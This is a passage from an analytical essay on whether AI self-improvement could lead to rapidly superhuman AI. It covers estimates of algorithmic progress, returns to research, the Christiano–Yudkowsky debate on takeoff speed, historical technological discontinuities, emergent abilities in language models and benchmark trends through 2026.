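Ho and colleagues had estimated that efficiency increased 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had brought the gains. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components made less than a twofold difference. Together, including the switch from the LSTM (the network design that transformers replaced), they brought a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

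To see whether the gains grow with scale, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. By extrapolation, the switch to transformers was worth a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. The better balance of model size and text that Hoffmann and colleagues found was worth 3.7, and the remaining improvements 2.6:

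352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

That is nearly 12 doublings of efficiency, and more than 10 of them come from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The remaining factor of about 6.5 is unexplained, but might come from better data or from many small inventions that weren't tested.

If this is right, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token and are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A series of ever larger models that all use this method appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but makes no progress compared with ordinary transformers.

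The extrapolation is long, since the largest models had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

The finding still complicates Chalmers's contrast between software and hardware. Someone who had invented the transformer in 2010 would have seen only a small part of its advantage on the computers of the time. Researchers today may also be overlooking methods that would work well only with far more computation. If chips became scarce, algorithmic progress might slow too.

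If computation stopped growing, software progress might slow less than the past suggests. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers whether researchers invented methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed amount of computation, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of it.

### Returns to research

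Whether better software can keep producing better software depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

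Say a laboratory has done 1,000 units of research so far and does another 1,000 a year. After one year, its cumulative effort has doubled. If r is 1, efficiency has doubled too, so the laboratory now does 2,000 units a year. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes another 2,000 units, which is again one year's work. If r is 2, efficiency has quadrupled, the laboratory does 4,000 units a year, and the next doubling takes only six months. If r is 0.5, efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.41, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years.

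| r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years |

Progress speeds up by itself only above 1. But even at 0.5, efficiency doubles by the end of the second round, which might be enough to reach AI+.

The best-known evidence of falling returns comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who showed in 2020 that ideas get harder to find in fields from agriculture to computer chips. By then, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In the example, ideas get harder to find even when r is exactly 1, because each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Over the roughly four decades that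 Bloom and his colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5.

AI software seems to be much closer to the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of staff and chips, which gives

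r ≈ log 3 / log 3 = 1.

### Do better researchers need more chips?

In the example, research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but researchers also need chips for their experiments. If every project needs one researcher and a hundred chips, a laboratory that doubles its researchers but not its chips gains nothing. Better researchers, however, may be able to do more with the same chips by choosing more informative experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

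AI companies use a lot of computation for research. By one estimate, only 10 per cent of the computation that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, by comparing how companies responded when the relative cost of researchers and chips changed. Their results were inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they also co-wrote.

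Better software can ease the shortage, since an experiment that takes half the computation can run twice as often on the same chips. But this helps less if researchers have to test new ideas at nearly full scale. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable ideas need such large tests, because their advantage looks modest in small models. If so, experiments have to grow as training runs do.

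Companies could settle much of this question themselves by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra chips and comparing their progress. More cheaply, they could ask managers how much faster their teams would get results with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

People still do much of the research today, so doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that such a doubling raises the resulting models' score on Epoch's capabilities index by about 4.5 points. Anthropic's staff survey implies that each point makes research 9 per cent more productive, so the doubling makes it about one and a half times as productive. If r is 1, research would have to become twice as productive for acceleration to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is the threshold for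 the whole loop, the loop's strength is therefore a little under 0.6.

This result depends heavily on the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and everything else stays the same, r is 2.1 and the loop's strength rises to about 1.2, which is enough. With the 2.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues found, the loop's strength falls below 0.4.

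Other corrections would lower it. The 9 per cent is based on the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers in 2026, and they estimated a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even with a twofold gain and tenfold annual progress, the loop's strength would be only about 0.6. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would reduce r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI systems that write code had grown a hundredfold in six months. For now, the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself, but companies haven't published the data needed to be sure.

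The loop may also be stronger for the industry as a whole than for any one company. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, companies that share their improvements can together achieve self-sustaining acceleration even if none of them could alone.

Better AI also brings in money, which buys more chips. This second loop works more slowly than the first, because a company has to earn or raise the money and wait for somebody to build the data centre. But it doesn't require r to be above 1, and it could relieve a shortage of computation that better software can't.

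Chalmers's argument requires AI's other abilities to improve along with its ability to improve AI. He recognised this in 2010 and distinguished a capacity that can amplify itself, such as programming ability, from the other capacities that people care about. An explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in scientific ability, for example, only if scientific ability rises with programming ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, and describes acceleration in the narrow ones as more likely in the near term.

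## Would further gains come gradually or in jumps?

A method may improve a little every year, stall for a long time and then leap, or leap once and stop, although estimates of the returns to research treat progress as a smooth curve. Chalmers's argument requires that a method still be easy to improve at the human level. Developers can judge this from their most recent gains if progress is steady, but those gains are a poor guide if it comes in jumps. A method might stall at the human level for so long that AI+ would not follow "soon", or a single leap might carry it from below the human level to well above it.

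### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI progress would be continuous. He thinks someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because worse versions are easier to build. The worse version would be almost as useful, so it would already have changed the world a great deal by the time the more powerful one arrived. Investors would also have a reason to fund it, because if a certain sum will buy an AI that can transform the economy, half that sum should buy something very profitable six months earlier.

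Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of 2.8 per cent a year, while doubling in four years would require 19 per cent a year. Christiano calls his scenario a "slow takeoff", which is confusing because AI has large effects earlier in this scenario than his opponents expect.

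Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful technology nearly always has precursors, but denies that they have a proportionate effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biology behind human intelligence but have not made proportionate progress towards reaching the Moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who share 95 per cent of our DNA, suggests a critical threshold in general intelligence. If so, a machine would become far more powerful once its designers added the last component needed to reach that threshold.

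A nuclear chain reaction, one of Yudkowsky's examples, shows how a tiny change can have such an effect. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows by about the same factor. AI research that is sped up by its own results could have a similar threshold. A design that lacks a single insight could also have one, since its other parts may be of little use until somebody supplies that insight.

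Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against his view, but still a weak one. He argues that chimpanzees were never selected for the ability to do science or build rockets, so there was no pressure for these abilities to improve step by step. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky replies that a small change in evolution had enormous consequences, so such changes exist, and AI developers may find one too. He also doubts that the intermediate systems would show up in economic output, because regulation and slow adoption would hold them back.

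They also disagree about past cases. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He thinks it contained few new ideas and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates the jump, and considers nuclear weapons the largest exception to gradual progress.

According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main disagreement is about whether improvement comes from existing systems moving further up their curves or from new kinds of system with steeper ones. For the step to AI+, Christiano's view has the advantage that people would have a long record of systems just below the human level and could see whether the method was still improving. If Yudkowsky is right, they might have no such record, but a system that had just crossed the threshold could probably gain a great deal from more computation.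 The method would be extendible in either case. Chalmers's first premise fails only if a method jumps to about the human level and then stops improving.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. It defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend would predict, and measures its size in years of progress at the past rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years, and large if it is more than 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the researchers judged that the new point clearly departed from a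 well-formed trend.

They examined 38 trends, and 20 of them had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. Twelve had a large and robust one. Ten events caused all of these:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
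| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
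| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | temperature of superconduction | 140 |

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, not from a random sample. The share of trends with a large, robust jump, 32 per cent, is therefore something like an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, only 14 per cent of all progress came from such jumps. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

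Some of the jumps have the kind of threshold that Yudkowsky describes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes then got faster every year without affecting the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record rose about fourfold at once, because it now reflected all those years of gradual improvement. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of planes could have predicted this. So one measure can jump while the measures it depends on improve steadily.

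Most jumps occurred in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, rather than in how well it served its purpose. Trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. For example, nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. This supports Christiano's view, since developers put most of their effort into overall usefulness.

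What happened after a jump matters most for extendibility, and it varied a lot. Nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years. The Egyptians built several pyramids taller than Djoser's within about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. In superconductors, by contrast, the record temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden arrival at human-level AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress, though not a reliable one, since progress in pyramid height soon stopped.

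The investigation included two measures of AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, did not cause one in image recognition either, although the earlier trend covered only two years. But the definition makes a discontinuity hard to achieve in a fast-moving field. If an ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress amounts to 30 doublings, or about a billionfold. An AI system two years ahead of the trend could shock everyone who works on AI without counting as a discontinuity.

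### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to offer clearer examples of jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On the MMLU exam, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

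A method that has plateaued on a task can still improve with more compute. The Word in Context test examines whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on its sentence. In one setting, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the network's design and proposed trying one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a design similar to GPT-3's, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

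Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, each of which the model gets right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's accuracy is

p^L.

A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task 0.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task about 60 per cent of the time. If scorers gave credit for single steps, the improvement would look modest, from an average of 45 correct steps to 49.5.

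The jump appears even if the model improves at a steady rate. If its error rate per step starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5 per cent to 7.7, 28, 53 and 73 per cent over four years. A small test exaggerates the jump. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model has about a 60 per cent chance of solving none, in which case it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

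Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

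This makes emergent abilities less mysterious, but they still matter. Someone who needs a working program or a valid proof gets little from one that is 90 per cent right, so the rise from 0.5 to 60 per cent is a jump in usefulness even if each step improved only gradually. Whether a slightly worse system is almost as useful, as Christiano claims, therefore depends on how many steps in a row it has to get right. AI research involves long chains of steps, so AI systems could become useful for it quite suddenly.

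Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual improvement, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice has a threshold too, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option highest. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point in MMLU performance that remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance began to improve only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

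Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck is another cause of jumps. They trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set their starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a procedure that worked for longer numbers and those that had not. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error.

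As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose that share is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four sizes, and that a successful network scores 90 and a failed one 0. The average scores are then 18, 36, 54 and 72. But somebody who trains only one network of each size might get 0, 0, 90 and 90, and would conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size. The one truly abrupt change came with depth, since networks with a single layer never learned the general procedure, however wide they were.

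Zhao and colleagues got similar results on MMLU using 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter model. They reset the last layer of each copy to random values and then trained the copies further. With the right mixture of training data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others did at least as well as guessing. All copies of a model three times as large learned the format.

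Jumps also occur within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces them to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length. Both papers used small models, and the largest in the first had 410 million parameters. A sudden change within one run matters little for Grace's question, which is whether a new system does much better than the previous one. But companies train very few models of the largest size, so their results are closer to Zhao and colleagues' single series than to the averages.

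### The record since 2023

The broadest measure of recent progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Growth has been fairly steady since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows faster growth rather than a sudden jump. The faster growth began in the same year that OpenAI released o1, its first model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length, but the timing doesn't prove that this training caused it.

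METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. By METR's January 2026 figures, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The rate of growth depends heavily on the period one fits:

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
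|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

A model that looks far ahead of the first trend may lie exactly on the third. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with the Great Eastern, a ship that was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

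In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by others, including the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than that. The newest models could therefore have improved suddenly or slowed down without METR's test showing it.

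Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more abrupt. This test, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. These scores come from the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games. With software that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, so part of a sudden gain can come from the software around the model.

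Even this rise looks steadier when the scores are converted to odds. A score of 0.5 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, 30.2 per cent to about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7 per cent to about 1.7 to 1. The odds rose roughly 86-fold in the first four months or so and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, or about threefold a month in both periods. Three scores by two companies' models can't establish a trend, and a threefold rise every month is extremely fast, but the scores show no single decisive moment between March and September.

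The index can rise smoothly while scores on individual tests jump, because it combines tests of different difficulty. If there are ten tests, each harder than the last, models might go from 0 to 100 per cent on the first in half a year, then do the same on the second, and so on. Each test would show a leap, while the average of all ten would rise by 10 points every half-year. Leaps are especially likely on new tests, because their designers usually choose problems that current models can't solve.

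The two pictures answer different questions, so neither is more correct than the other. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* shows that even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve in a graph of British output. Such a curve is little help in predicting when a particular trade will collapse. Similarly, the index is a good guide to how fast AI is improving overall, but if AI+ depends on one ability that few tests measure, that ability could arrive suddenly without causing a jump in the index.

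### How each method tends to advance

Hand-written systems usually improve through small patches, as XCON did rule by rule. The chess ratings in AI Impacts' investigation come largely from programs with hand-written evaluation, and they rose so smoothly that a point only four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. Larger steps came when programmers changed the method, as when Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network. If people reached the human level through patches, they would probably pass it the same way, and the main uncertainty would be how much work each patch took.

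Machine learning improves along predictable curves while developers keep the same recipe. Scaling laws describe these curves for the loss, but not for every ability. New training methods put models on a different curve, and nobody can predict when someone will invent one. The difficulty of the step from human-level AI to AI+ therefore depends on how far along its curve a method is when it reaches human level. If the method is new, easy improvements are likely to remain, as they did when developers had just begun large-scale reinforcement learning. Further progress might require another invention if the method is near the end of its curve.

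Evolving populations often stay on a plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly, as Avida's programs did when they acquired their hardest function. Anyone who had stopped Lenski's experiment just before one population began to feed on citrate would have reported that the bacteria couldn't do it. Similarly, if an evolved system stalled at the human level, engineers couldn't tell from the plateau alone whether the next improvement was a thousand generations away or would never come.
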